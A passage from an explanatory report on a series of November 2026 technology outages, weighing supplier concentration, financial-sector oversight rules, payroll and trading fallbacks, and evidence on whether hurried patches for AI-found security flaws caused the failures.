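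During the call, the adviser should give the order a reference and have the broker read back the share name, the quantity and any price limit, and both should note the time. Before placing the order again, the adviser should ask the broker whether the first one went through and, if it did not, get confirmation that the broker has cancelled it. Any email about the order should say that it confirms a telephone order and is not a new one. When the queued confirmations arrive, someone should match each to a single line in the log.

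### Payroll when the payroll system is down

An employer that loses its payroll system first has to find out whether it has already sent the pay file. In the US, wages usually travel in a batch file through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that banks share. If the employer has sent the file but nobody has acknowledged it, sending it again could pay the whole staff twice. For the wholesaler's 250 employees, at an invented average of $1,600 each, the mistake would cost $400,000, and the wholesaler would have to discuss it with each employee.

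When acknowledgements were late on 3 March, the Federal Reserve, which runs part of the network, likewise advised banks not to resend a file that was still processing and awaiting an acknowledgement (Federal Reserve Financial Services, *Alert Service Issue*, 2026). An employer should ask its bank or payroll provider for the file's status and follow the same rule.

If the payroll file has definitely not left, the employer can pay everyone the same take-home amount as last time and correct it later. Someone who normally receives $1,600 but has earned $1,750 this time gets the remaining $150 in the next run. To do this, the employer needs a secure copy of the last payroll, including bank details, stored outside the payroll system, and a way to pay through the bank directly. It should agree with staff beforehand how it will recover any overpayment, since some states restrict deductions from wages.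 If only a few people need money urgently, it may be simpler to give them an advance and wait for the system to recover.

Most Workday customers probably didn't need this in November, because the outage ran from Friday evening into Saturday, when few payroll payments move. The same outage on the afternoon before payday would have been much harder to wait out. Delays can also begin beyond the employer's control. In 2023 an error at The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, held up paycheck deposits. Fortune (2023) reported complaints that the delay had put automatic mortgage, rent and credit-card payments at risk. An employer can't fix such an error, but it can tell staff promptly and give them a letter to show a landlord or lender.

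When the payroll system comes back, the employer again risks paying people twice, because the delayed run may still be scheduled and the system has no record of what the employer paid by hand. Somebody has to put that run on hold and enter the advances against each employee's pay before releasing it.

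## The case that reliance on a few suppliers is the main weakness

Most fallbacks depend on other organisations still being able to operate. A bookkeeper with a payment in doubt needs to be able to reach the supplier by telephone, and a law firm's second email system is of little use if the client can't read its mail. On 12 and 13 November a very large number of organisations lost the same service at once. Some politicians, researchers and journalists concluded that the main weakness is that everyone relies on so few technology suppliers, and that a company can't fix this by planning only for itself.

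### What stopped at the same time

*One Microsoft glitch stalled courts, government offices and police* (Lin, 2026), published in Fortune, gives examples of the disruption. Courts in Maine warned that requests for protection orders emailed after 12:30 p.m. on Thursday might never have arrived. In Los Angeles County, the sheriff, the city police and the district attorney all had trouble with email. A criminal trial in Manchester, England, stopped for the day while court staff looked for a fax machine. Unity Health Toronto, which runs several hospitals, declared a Code Grey, its alert for infrastructure failures.

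One fault reached the police, courts and hospitals, and someone who fears a violent partner may need all three in the same week. Gissou Nia of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said in *Microsoft outage hits courts, Congress* (Lotz, 2026) that courts can extend ordinary deadlines, but that a lost request for an urgent order is more serious. By the time a judge sees the request, the other party may have left the country or emptied an account.

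Lily Hay Newman and Matt Burgess of Wired, whom Heer quotes, trace Microsoft's position to the personal computer era. Many organisations built their work around its email and documents because they had used Windows for decades. Andrew Cullen, in Information Age's *Microsoft outage shows big tech can't be 'too big to fail'* (2026), adds that companies used to buy software outright and could skip versions they didn't want. They now rent it over the internet, often on long contracts, which gives the supplier more control. In July, Microsoft installed its faulty fix on gateways that its customers shared, and no customer could decline it.

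Cullen compares the large technology companies to the banks of 2008. He argues that they need no bailout when they fail because everybody else bears the cost. He puts Microsoft's contractual penalties at a reported maximum of $800 million a day, which is less than $2 a day for each of the 430 million users he cites. Investors reacted calmly. Heer noted on 13 November that the week's biggest falls in Microsoft's share price came before the outage. If customers and shareholders do little to punish a failure, the supplier has less reason to prevent another.

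### How concentration risk works

Concentration risk is the danger that a fault at one supplier will stop many organisations that depend on it at once. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, warned that one fault at a provider with thousands of client firms can "reverberate across the financial system", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

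Suppose ten hospitals in a region each run their own email, and each system is down on 1% of days for unrelated reasons. Each hospital loses three or four days a year, but the chance that all ten lose the same day is negligible, so a hospital in trouble can send urgent referrals through a neighbour. Now suppose all ten move to one supplier whose service is down on 0.1% of days. Each hospital loses about one day every three years, a tenth of what it lost before, but all ten lose the same day and none can help the others.

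The best argument that separate planning isn't enough is that each hospital chose its supplier sensibly, yet the region is worse prepared for a severe outage. A hospital comparing suppliers has every reason to count the hours it would lose itself, but little reason to consider what happens when its neighbours choose the same supplier.

### How two services can share one weak point

A company may think it has two suppliers when both rely on a third. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) describes how a power problem in a single Google Cloud availability zone in London disrupted banks, courts and websites on 20 October. An availability zone is a data centre, or a group of them, with its own power supply. A business that kept accounts at two banks for safety could have lost access to both if each bank ran its systems in that zone. Monzo, an app-based bank, has built a completely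 separate backup bank for this kind of failure.

The shared part can also be something as ordinary as email. Lin reports that the jail in Arapahoe County, Colorado, could not process online bond payments during the Microsoft outage because its staff weren't receiving the confirmation emails. The payment website may have worked, but anyone who wanted a prisoner released immediately had to pay in person.

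A small shared part can cancel much of the benefit of a second supplier. Suppose two email services are each down for 26 hours a year. If their failures are independent, and staff can switch instantly, both are down together for about five minutes a year. If instead outages at a cloud data centre that both use cause nine of each service's 26 hours of downtime, both are down together for at least nine hours a year.

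A company should ask both suppliers which cloud, region and sign-in system they use before it buys a second service. Their answers may be incomplete, since suppliers have suppliers of their own, and the answers can change without notice. A regulator that collects them from hundreds of firms is much more likely to spot a data centre they all share.

### Spreading customers across suppliers

Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, told Breese (2026) in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* that it would be "totally impossible" for the British government to leave Microsoft and Amazon tomorrow. Gese would instead spread critical infrastructure across at least a couple more cloud providers. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, points to France, which has diversified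 its suppliers so that "not everyone's on Microsoft" when a failure occurs.

Pao-Li Chang and Lin Ma make a similar case in The Straits Times' *Outlook outage* (2026), arguing that governments already spread their purchases of food, energy and medicine, and that digital services need backups too. The comparison is fair for the risk, but switching digital services is harder. People can eat rice from a new supplier the day it arrives, whereas a new email service is nearly useless until staff have accounts, addresses and their old messages.

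Customers can be spread across suppliers without any of them paying for two. If five of the ten hospitals used one supplier and five used another equally reliable one, all ten would lose email together on about one day in a million. One half of the region or the other would lose email roughly every 16 months, about twice as often as the whole region did before, but the unaffected half could help. Hospitals on different systems may find it harder to share calendars and documents on ordinary days.

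### Domestic suppliers and open software

Others want suppliers from their own country. IPPR defines digital sovereignty as a country's ability "to control and shape the technology it relies on". On 13 November, Lisa Smart, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson in Britain, called for an urgent plan to secure digital sovereignty and stop relying on a few large US companies. The outage came as EU leaders were meeting in Dublin about AI. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push*, reported renewed calls from French President Emmanuel Macron, lawmakers and Mistral to cut reliance on US technology. Mistral, a French AI company, stands to gain from such a change. Cullen also wants Australia to pursue digital sovereignty.

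The proposal mixes two dangers. A supplier's systems can break, or the supplier can withdraw its service, perhaps because its government orders it to. The International Criminal Court decided to drop Microsoft because of the risk of withdrawal, after the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court. A domestic supplier is a sensible protection against withdrawal, but it does not by itself make a breakdown less likely or less damaging. A British or French company with Microsoft's July defect and Microsoft's market share would have stopped just as many courts. Breese makes the same point about replacing one monopoly with another.

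Buyers may also have little to switch to. Powell said there "isn't necessarily a British version" good enough for the public sector at present. Ian Murray, the minister who answered for the government in Parliament, listed £500 million for a sovereign AI fund, £1 billion for AI hardware and £2 billion for quantum technology. None of that money is for office email, and Powell thinks the emphasis on AI neglects older problems, especially in cloud services.

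France's answer includes La Suite, a set of open-source office tools for public servants. Anyone may inspect, run and modify the code, so a government can change hosting companies and keep the software. Open standards, which are published formats that rival products can use, would help in a similar way. Email already has them, which is why an Outlook user can send a message to a Gmail user. Permissions, shared calendars and sign-in rules are much harder to move. Heer argues that Microsoft has no serious competitor across its whole range of connected products, so a medium-sized business that wanted to leave would struggle to find a replacement.

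### Did concentration cause the other outages?

Several of the November outages are weak evidence for the argument, because JPMorgan, the NSA and apparently United had trouble with systems they ran themselves. Only the Microsoft and Workday outages are clear cases of an outside service failing and stopping thousands of organisations.

The FAA's failure can support either side. The network was old and belonged to a public agency, so it is hardly an example of rushing to rent from a big technology company. Yet every US airline relies on the same air traffic control system, and the FAA relied on one contractor for the network. The remedy in this case has to be spare capacity inside that one system. An Irish Times editorial (2026) paired this failure with Microsoft's and asked whether those who depend on such systems are properly prepared.

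Suppliers also appear to be a large part of the problem in European finance, but not most of it. Third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the EU's rules, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many people each failure affected, and supplier faults may well affect more. Reliance on a few suppliers explains how far the damage spread in November much better than it explains the initial failures.

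The damage also had limits. Shay Cleary, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts in the US, told Lotz that courts typically have manual backup plans. Lin reports that emergency phone lines in Britain and emergency services in Singapore kept working. Murray told Parliament there were "no major critical service impacts", though he admitted that a longer outage could have been more serious. His description is too generous, because Breese reports that almost all NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, lost email and that some operations, including caesareans, did not go ahead.

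### What a second supplier costs

The food wholesaler from the earlier example has 250 employees. At an invented price of $5 per person a month, a second email service would cost $15,000 a year. Two hours of practice for each employee, at $40 an hour, would add $20,000. If only the 20 people who deal with urgent orders need the service, the total falls to $2,800. The smaller purchase is probably better for most companies.

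Besides costing money, the second service needs its own administrators and security settings, and it holds another copy of customers' data that a criminal could steal. The software that synchronizes the two address books can also break.

Adding a second supplier helps only when either one can do the whole job alone, and otherwise it can make things worse. If the wholesaler puts email with one supplier and files with another, and each service is down for 26 hours a year, any job that needs both could be held up for up to 52 hours.

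Bringing email back in-house is an even less certain improvement. The Microsoft outage lasted about 0.27% of a year, so a small firm's own server would have to be down for less than a day a year to do better. If the server broke at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody could repair it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the firm would lose email for 63 hours. This comparison somewhat understates Microsoft's downtime because, as Heer points out, it had several other outages in 2026. But newspapers rarely report small firms' outages, so people who rely on press coverage will tend to overestimate how reliable those firms' servers are.

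Some specialists build the duplication into their product. Form3, a British payments technology company, runs its services on several cloud providers at the same time, so that losing one shouldn't require a switch to an untested standby. A bank that uses Form3 depends less on any one cloud, but it now depends on Form3. The British Treasury evidently thinks many banks do, because on 17 November it put Form3 on its list of suppliers whose failure could hit many financial firms at once.

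### What the rules require

Governments have done the most to address reliance on a few suppliers in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets three EU regulators name critical technology suppliers and supervise them directly, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 cloud outage, which affected numerous financial firms, as evidence of the danger.

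| | EU (DORA) | UK (critical third parties) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2025 | Rules from January 2025, first suppliers from 13 July 2026 |
| Suppliers named | 19, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud businesses | Nine, including the same three |
| Who oversees them | The EU's banking, insurance and markets regulators | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA |
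| What suppliers face | Examination of their governance, risk management and resilience | Six fundamental rules, resilience tests, regular self-assessments and reports of major incidents |
| What customers must do | Keep a register of technology contracts, and assess concentration risk and plan an exit for important functions | Manage the risks from their own suppliers under existing rules |

National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* explains that EU regulators start from the contract registers when they choose which suppliers to name. These registers let them see a shared dependency that no single bank could. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* describes the fundamental rules of the British regime, and Tech Monitor lists the tests and reports it requires.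 Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, puts the current total of designated firms at nine.

Neither regime lets a bank pass responsibility to its supplier. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*, the UK regime complements firms' own duties and does not replace them. Neely thinks this is awkward for banks, which answer to customers for infrastructure they don't control and can't easily supervise.

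Microsoft's Irish subsidiary had been under British oversight for four months when the gateways froze. A regulator examining its governance would have been very unlikely to find a defect that Microsoft's own tests had missed. Oversight has a better chance of improving how suppliers contain failures and recover from them. Regulators could ask why the barriers between regions failed and why it took so long to undo old code. The FCA also wants suppliers to share information with firms promptly, and Microsoft's customers complained that it had not done so.

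The bigger limitation is that both regimes leave out courts, police and hospitals, whose troubles in November gave the argument much of its force. Britain's oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and even there it may not reach ordinary office email. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that some risk managers doubt how much control EU regulators will have over US cloud companies when the EU's list includes only some of their European subsidiaries.

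The rules are still spreading within finance. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) described pressure on clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, to use more than one cloud supplier. In September the European Banking Authority published guidelines on suppliers of non-technology services, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). On 2 December, *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported that European supervisors also expect AI companies to come under DORA's direct oversight.

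### How British officials responded

The Treasury named five new critical suppliers on the last day of the November outages, but they were the second group in a rolling programme, so the timing is probably a coincidence. A week later, the regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers. Their consultation runs until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If the suppliers have to pay, they may eventually pass the cost on to their customers.

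The House of Commons Commission, which runs the Commons' administration, said in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026) that members and staff lost access to email but debates went ahead on 13 November under its continuity arrangements. Normal service returned by 6 p.m. Parliament is reviewing its experience, and the review will cover how to support members and staff if their usual services are unavailable. The Commission also pointed out that not all of Parliament's systems rely on Microsoft.

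Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, raised a more basic problem in UK Parliament's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026). When her committee reported on the state's dependence on a few US suppliers, the government could not say how much it was spending on technology or with whom. Banks in the EU have to keep a register of their technology contracts. Without such a register, a government that wants to diversify can't tell which services to move first, or whether two of them already share a supplier.

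## Whether hurried fixes for AI-found flaws caused the outages

Reliance on a few suppliers helps explain how far the November outages spread, but not what set them off. By the evening of 17 November, many people believed that most of the outages were caused by security fixes that organisations had rushed to install because AI models were finding software weaknesses so quickly.

A board would spend its money differently depending on whether hurried fixes caused the outages. If they did, the company should change how it installs fixes, with more testing, smaller batches and staged rollouts, which put a fix on a few machines first and on more only if nothing breaks. If they didn't, the money is better spent on replacing old equipment and on ordinary change control, which means reviewing and testing each change and being ready to undo it. Practising how to undo a change is worth paying for either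 way. But a new network and a bigger team to test patches are separate budget requests, and few companies can fund both in full.

### The case for a link

Nicole Perlroth, who covered cybersecurity for The New York Times for a decade, made the best-known version of the argument in a thread on X on 17 November. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reports that the thread drew more than a million views. Perlroth listed the failures at Microsoft, the FAA, the banks and the NSA, and explained what she thought was behind them. In her account, AI helps people find flaws faster and attackers exploit them sooner, so organisations have less time to test each fix and a fix is more likely to break something.

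In the full thread, which Menon reposted on Substack, Perlroth wrote of the November outages that nothing she was hearing contradicted the official line that "most of this is the result of screwy updates". Such updates need not be security fixes, let alone fixes for flaws that AI found. She also predicted a run of failures that attackers, faulty updates or the complexity of modern systems might set off. Almost any future outage would seem to confirm the prediction, because it covers so many causes.

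Later that evening Jeff Stein of The Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same thing, that attempts to fix flaws identified by AI caused the outages. Stein relied on three anonymous people familiar with the private conversations, and The Next Web had not verified his report when Stanciuc (2026) summarised it there in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. Perlroth took Stein's report as confirmation, writing "Sounds like this was, actually, the case."

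According to Stein's sources, the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. Restarts could cause this. Many fixes take effect only after a server restarts, so a company usually takes a few machines out of service at a time. If it has 100 servers and a fix takes out five of them, the other 95 can share the work. If four teams each do this on the same night, 20 servers may be out, and each of the remaining 80 carries 25% more work than usual. Some servers may then fail to restart, and two fixes that work separately may conflict.

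Banks and the NSA ought to know what happened to their own systems, so Stein's report deserves some weight. But an engineer's finding may have passed through an executive, a member of Congress and an anonymous source before it reached him, and could easily have lost detail. The executives also had no inside knowledge of Microsoft's gateways or the FAA's routers. The extract in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) refers to "this week's" outages. Read literally, that excludes the Microsoft, FAA and Workday outages, which happened the week before. A bank also has some reason to prefer blaming a patch, since a fix that went wrong while protecting customers sounds more responsible than a bug nobody had noticed.

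Some headlines went further than Stein had. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) is one example, though the article explains that the trouble came from updates meant to defend against AI-assisted attacks. Stein's sources blamed people for installing too many fixes at once, which is different from saying that AI wrote a faulty fix or that an AI agent broke something. A Slashdot reader suspected that AI had written the patches but offered no evidence.

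### The NSA and the banks

The NSA outage is the strongest case for a link, because a senior official has publicly attributed it to such fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, in an interview with Price and Claman (2026), *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*. He said that after organisations installed the fixes, some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and "That is what has happened at the NSA today." AI had helped to find the PHP flaws, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) in an Associated Press article, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources besides Clayton who traced the outage to PHP patching.

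The agency itself blamed scheduled maintenance and did not mention PHP (EconoTimes, *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because installing a fix is a normal part of maintenance. Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and had no obvious reason to invent a mistake by one of them.

It is less clear that the NSA was in a hurry. On 21 October, the agency had told other organisations to patch the PHP flaws, warning that an attacker could take over a web server without logging in. If it installed its own fix on 17 November, that was 27 days later and during scheduled maintenance. It may still have cut short its testing, but Clayton's remarks don't show that it did.

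Clayton's description also does not specify what was wrong with the systems that failed to restart. A server can run for months with a damaged setting or a missing file that matters only when it starts up. If that happened here, the fix may have been sound and the restart may have exposed an old problem. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, reported that people familiar with the network said it appeared to be working again by 20 November.

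For the banks, the evidence comes mainly from Congress. Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 17 November that "the evidence so far points toward legitimate efforts to secure our systems". He called this preliminary, named no system and gave no technical findings, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). The next day, a spokesperson for Warner told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches were linked to the NSA failure and to "the banking outages".

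Warner's office and Stein's sources may not be independent. Stein reported what banks and the NSA had told members of Congress, and Warner is one of the members they would be most likely to tell. If both accounts come from the same briefing, they count as one piece of evidence.

The banks were under pressure to patch. Forlini notes that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos. That makes a botched fix at a large bank more plausible. But Bank of America said its own systems worked normally on 16 November, and JPMorgan Chase, the bank that admitted a fault, has not mentioned a security fix. The "software bug" it blamed could have come from a hurried patch or an ordinary update, or it could have been there for years.

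Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also wrote that some of the outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches", though he did not say which. Forlini interviewed several other specialists who described how overloaded staff might install a fix without testing it fully. Their experience is good evidence that this happens, but none claimed to have seen it at JPMorgan or the NSA.

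### The case against

Most of the operators' explanations do not involve a security fix. L3Harris blamed incompatible routers for the FAA's failure, Workday was investigating its weekly maintenance, and Apple mentioned only an internal update. Microsoft blamed a fix, but one it had begun installing in July.

A change that causes an outage may have nothing to do with flaws found by AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that most of the outages came from "an upgrade or a fix gone wrong" and treats them as a sign that AI is finding flaws faster than people can repair them. But L3Harris was installing a router at the FAA because the network was old, and a company can make a mistake in that kind of work even when no one is finding new flaws.

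Microsoft has said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Microsoft seems to be denying that an AI system caused the failure. It did not say what the July fix was for, whether it closed a security flaw or, if it did, who found the flaw. Two details make it less likely that the outage came from a hurried fix for an AI-found flaw. The fix had been running for more than three months, so it was not rushed out in November. Microsoft also wrote it only for its gateway servers, whereas a security flaw in Windows would normally require a fix for every customer.

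Microsoft's final report attributes the shortage of gateway servers on 12 November to planned maintenance. If that maintenance was to install security fixes, patching would have helped to trigger the outage, even though the defect came from elsewhere. Microsoft hasn't said what the maintenance was for, and it says the shortage would have been harmless without the July defect.

Grantham-Philips and colleagues also found that the government and the companies all said there was no evidence linking the disruptions. Perlroth's argument could still hold, because separate failures can share the same underlying pressure to fix flaws quickly. Suppose JPMorgan and the NSA each botched a fix for a different flaw under that pressure. Officials could truthfully call the failures unrelated, since neither would have caused the other and no attacker would connect them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This,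 I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no evidence of a connection but said in the same remarks that patching can cause a "short-term disruption".

The fact-checking site Crosscheck was harsher about Stein's report. Its article *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the report's main claim misleading, on the grounds that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. Only the FAA's explanation does, and only if the claim is meant to cover every outage. The NSA's and JPMorgan's explanations are compatible with the claim, because maintenance can include patching and a patch can contain a bug. Crosscheck also rated the wider theory about AI and patching unproven, and that rating is easier to accept.

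Other officials gave explanations that only partly match the patching theory. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed people for "pushing new technology on top of really old computer systems", which sounds more like technical debt than hurried security work. Parks (2026) reported in *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’* that by 22 November Clayton was telling the public to expect more disruption from AI model and computing updates, a much broader category than fixes for flaws in PHP.

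### Could it have been a flooding attack?

Matthew Andriani (2026) argued in *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, a Fortune commentary published on 17 November, that the failures at Microsoft, the FAA and the banks resembled a deliberate flood of traffic. He found the operators' explanations inadequate and urged boards to demand better ones. Andriani runs MazeBolt, a company that sells tests of how well an organisation would withstand such a flood. Fortune disclosed this above the article.

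In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an attacker directs thousands of computers, often ordinary machines infected with malicious software, to send requests to one service at once. Each request may look legitimate, but together they use up the service's capacity, so real customers can't get through. Blocking one sender does little good because the requests come from so many places.

Andriani's best example is the FAA, whose network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. He calls a flood like this "the textbook definition" of a denial of service. The network was certainly overloaded, but ordinary traffic can also cause an overload, as when crowds of people buy concert tickets. L3Harris says the attempts came from routers inside the network. An attacker could in principle have tampered with those routers, but nobody has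 reported any sign of it.

The comparison is weaker for Microsoft. An attack would normally show up as a surge of traffic from outside, but Microsoft traced the extra load to its own transfer of Teams traffic. Microsoft had not yet published a full report, as Andriani wrote, but it had named the July defect two days before his article appeared. He also wrote that Chase had not said what its technical issue was, although JPMorgan had said on the Monday that a software bug was to blame.

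Andriani thinks the timing is suspicious because three major failures in five days make a pattern, but clusters also occur by chance. If failures of this size happen independently, 20 times a year on average, and the year is divided into five-day periods, the chance that at least one period contains three or more failures is nearly one in five. The chance is higher if the five days can start on any date. Seven in six days would be far more surprising at that rate, but the longer list includes smaller failures, such as United's delay of less than two hours, that might have attracted little notice in a quieter week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues even include trouble signing in to Marriott's website.

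Officials and companies denied there had been an attack. Microsoft said there was no indication of "malicious or cyber activity", and Chase said its problem was "not cyber related". Mullin saw no indication of a "nefarious attack" on the FAA and later said he was 98% confident that the outages were not a cyberattack. Warner agreed, and on 19 November he repeated that there was "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack" (Thompson, 2026, *Warner on recent tech outages*).

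Andriani reasonably questions early denials of this kind. "No indication" on the first day is weaker than a finding after investigators have examined the equipment, and a company has an incentive to choose the milder label because admitting an attack brings questions from regulators and investors. The CIA breach lends his suspicion some support, since the public learned that intruders had entered one of the agency's unclassified systems from The New York Times and an anonymous source. But an incentive to hide an attack isn't evidence that one occurred, and the fuller accounts that Microsoft and L3Harris have given since his article explain their failures without an attacker.

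His advice is more useful than his theory. A board can ask a supplier where the excess traffic came from, how far it exceeded the normal level and what had recently changed. It can also ask whether the company's own website would survive a deliberate flood of traffic, which is worth knowing even if nobody attacked anyone in November. Testing under heavy load can also reveal faults unrelated to attacks, and a heavier test on newer machines might have found Microsoft's July defect.

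### The verdict on each outage

An outage supports the claim that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws caused the outages if there is direct evidence of such a fix. It contradicts the claim if a reasonably detailed account gives a different cause.

| Outage | Link to AI-found flaws | Reason | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Unknown, probably none | The fix dates from July, and its purpose is undisclosed | The purpose of the July fix and of the November maintenance |
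| FAA | Contradicted | Every account describes routers and cabling, not a security fix | The investigators' final finding and the work orders for both sites |
| Workday | Unknown, probably none | Staff were checking weekly maintenance on a standby site | A review stating what that maintenance installed and how the standby site reached live data |
| United | Unknown | The airline has given no cause | A record of changes to the system that supplies aircraft weights |
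| JPMorgan Chase | Unknown, with some second-hand support | Warner's office and Stein's sources blame patches, while the bank mentions only a bug | The date and purpose of the last change to the faulty system |
| Apple | Unknown | The company has not described its internal update | The contents of the update and the reason for it |
| NSA | Supported, but haste is unproven | Clayton named the PHP fixes, and CBS News found other sources who agreed | The maintenance record, showing which fix staff installed and how they tested it |

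Only the NSA's outage has good evidence that a hurried fix for an AI-found flaw caused it, and only the FAA's has a detailed account that points to another cause. Whether such fixes caused the other five is unknown. Good evidence is most likely to emerge for JPMorgan's, because an office with access to intelligence briefings has already linked that outage to a hurried fix. It is unlikely to emerge for Workday's. The company's weekly maintenance may well include security fixes, but it caused harm because a standby site could reach live databases, and the same maintenance would have been harmless if that site had been well isolated.

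The conclusion about the FAA outage could still change, since its cause is in dispute. To establish a link, investigators would have to find that somebody installed the router, or changed its software, to close a security flaw. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy instead described a contractor's "routine maintenance" to replace copper wiring with fibre, and L3Harris and HPE disagree about whose device malfunctioned.

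The evidence that hurried fixes caused the November outages is too limited to justify a company slowing its security fixes, or blaming its patching team for an outage it hasn't investigated. The evidence for old equipment and poor change control is also inconclusive, but it applies to more of the outages. The FAA's network was old, Workday's standby site was poorly separated from its live one, and Microsoft tested its fix on machines unlike those it used. Even the NSA's failure may have been partly due to these causes, if its servers had an old problem that a restart exposed.

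### How better evidence could emerge

Full post-incident reviews would settle most of the unknown cases if they gave the reason for each change as well as the technical fault. To show that a fix was hurried, they would also need to state when the organisation learned of the flaw, when it installed the fix, and which normal tests, if any, staff skipped or shortened. Microsoft has published the most detailed review of the seven, but it does not give the purpose of the July fix.

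Congress may be able to obtain some of this. Senator Josh Hawley has called for a briefing on the outages (Saul, 2026, *Hawley calls for Congress to be briefed on outages affecting consumers*). Members could ask JPMorgan's executives to confirm on the record what, according to Stein's sources, the executives admitted in private. The NSA's maintenance records are probably classified, but the intelligence committees could read them and publish a one-sentence conclusion. Large customers of Microsoft and Workday can ask their account managers the same questions, and their contracts may entitle them to an answer.

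Judging whether hurried fixes are unusually dangerous requires knowing how many caused no trouble, and even seven perfect reviews would leave that out because they would cover only changes that went wrong. A company can work it out from its own records. Suppose that over a year it installed 400 urgent security fixes, six of which caused an incident, and made 2,000 ordinary changes, ten of which did. The rates are 1.5% and 0.5%, so the urgent fixes were three times as likely to cause an incident. Some of the difference might arise because urgent fixes tend to go to the busiest systems, and some could be luck, since there were only six incidents. But the board would still learn more about its own patching from this comparison than from the cause of JPMorgan's outage.

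## How quickly companies should install security fixes

Even if a company's records show that urgent security fixes cause more incidents than ordinary changes do, that alone doesn't justify installing them later, because attackers can use the flaw until the fix is installed. But waiting can help if a fix is faulty, because companies that installed it earlier will probably discover the fault, and the supplier may correct it before others install it.

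Goldstein, who used to let patches "bake in" for this reason, thinks waiting is now too risky. Waiting has also always depended on other companies installing the fix first. If every company waited a week, they would all install it on the same day and learn nothing from one another.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, is more worried about haste. He told CBS News on 22 November that organisations were patching "at a pace we have never seen before" (Silverman, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*, 2026). He thinks the pace is especially risky for older systems. Former security officials gave a similar warning about downtime (DiMolfetta, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, 2026).

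Smith still told people to install updates on their phones and laptops. This is consistent with his warning, because a bad update on one laptop may waste its owner's afternoon, while a bad update on a payment system can hold up thousands of customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared patching to a vaccine that leaves a sore arm. The comparison understates the risk of hurried fixes, since vaccines go through long trials and their side effects are mostly known.

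### How many fixes there are

Goldstein cites Krebs on Security for his figure of nearly 1,100 Microsoft fixes in November, and Gotechtor, a technology site, for more than 300 Apple fixes in a single October release. Both figures count flaws, not installations. Microsoft combines most of its Windows fixes into one monthly package, so a company might install a few packages instead of 1,100 fixes. Many of the flaws will also be in products the company doesn't use.

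A company usually can't leave one fix out of a package, even if that fix breaks its printers. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, independently of the others. A package of 110 fixes then has about a 1% chance of breaking something important, and a package of 1,100 has about a 10% chance. Bigger packages are therefore riskier to install, even if the individual fixes are as good as before, but they are also riskier to postpone because they close more security holes.

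OpenAI expects findings like its recent ones to "increase sharply in the coming months" (Ortutay, 2026, *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*).

### What a negative time to exploitation means

Time to exploitation is the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw. If the first attack comes four days before the fix, the time is minus four days. Some researchers count from the day the flaw becomes public instead.

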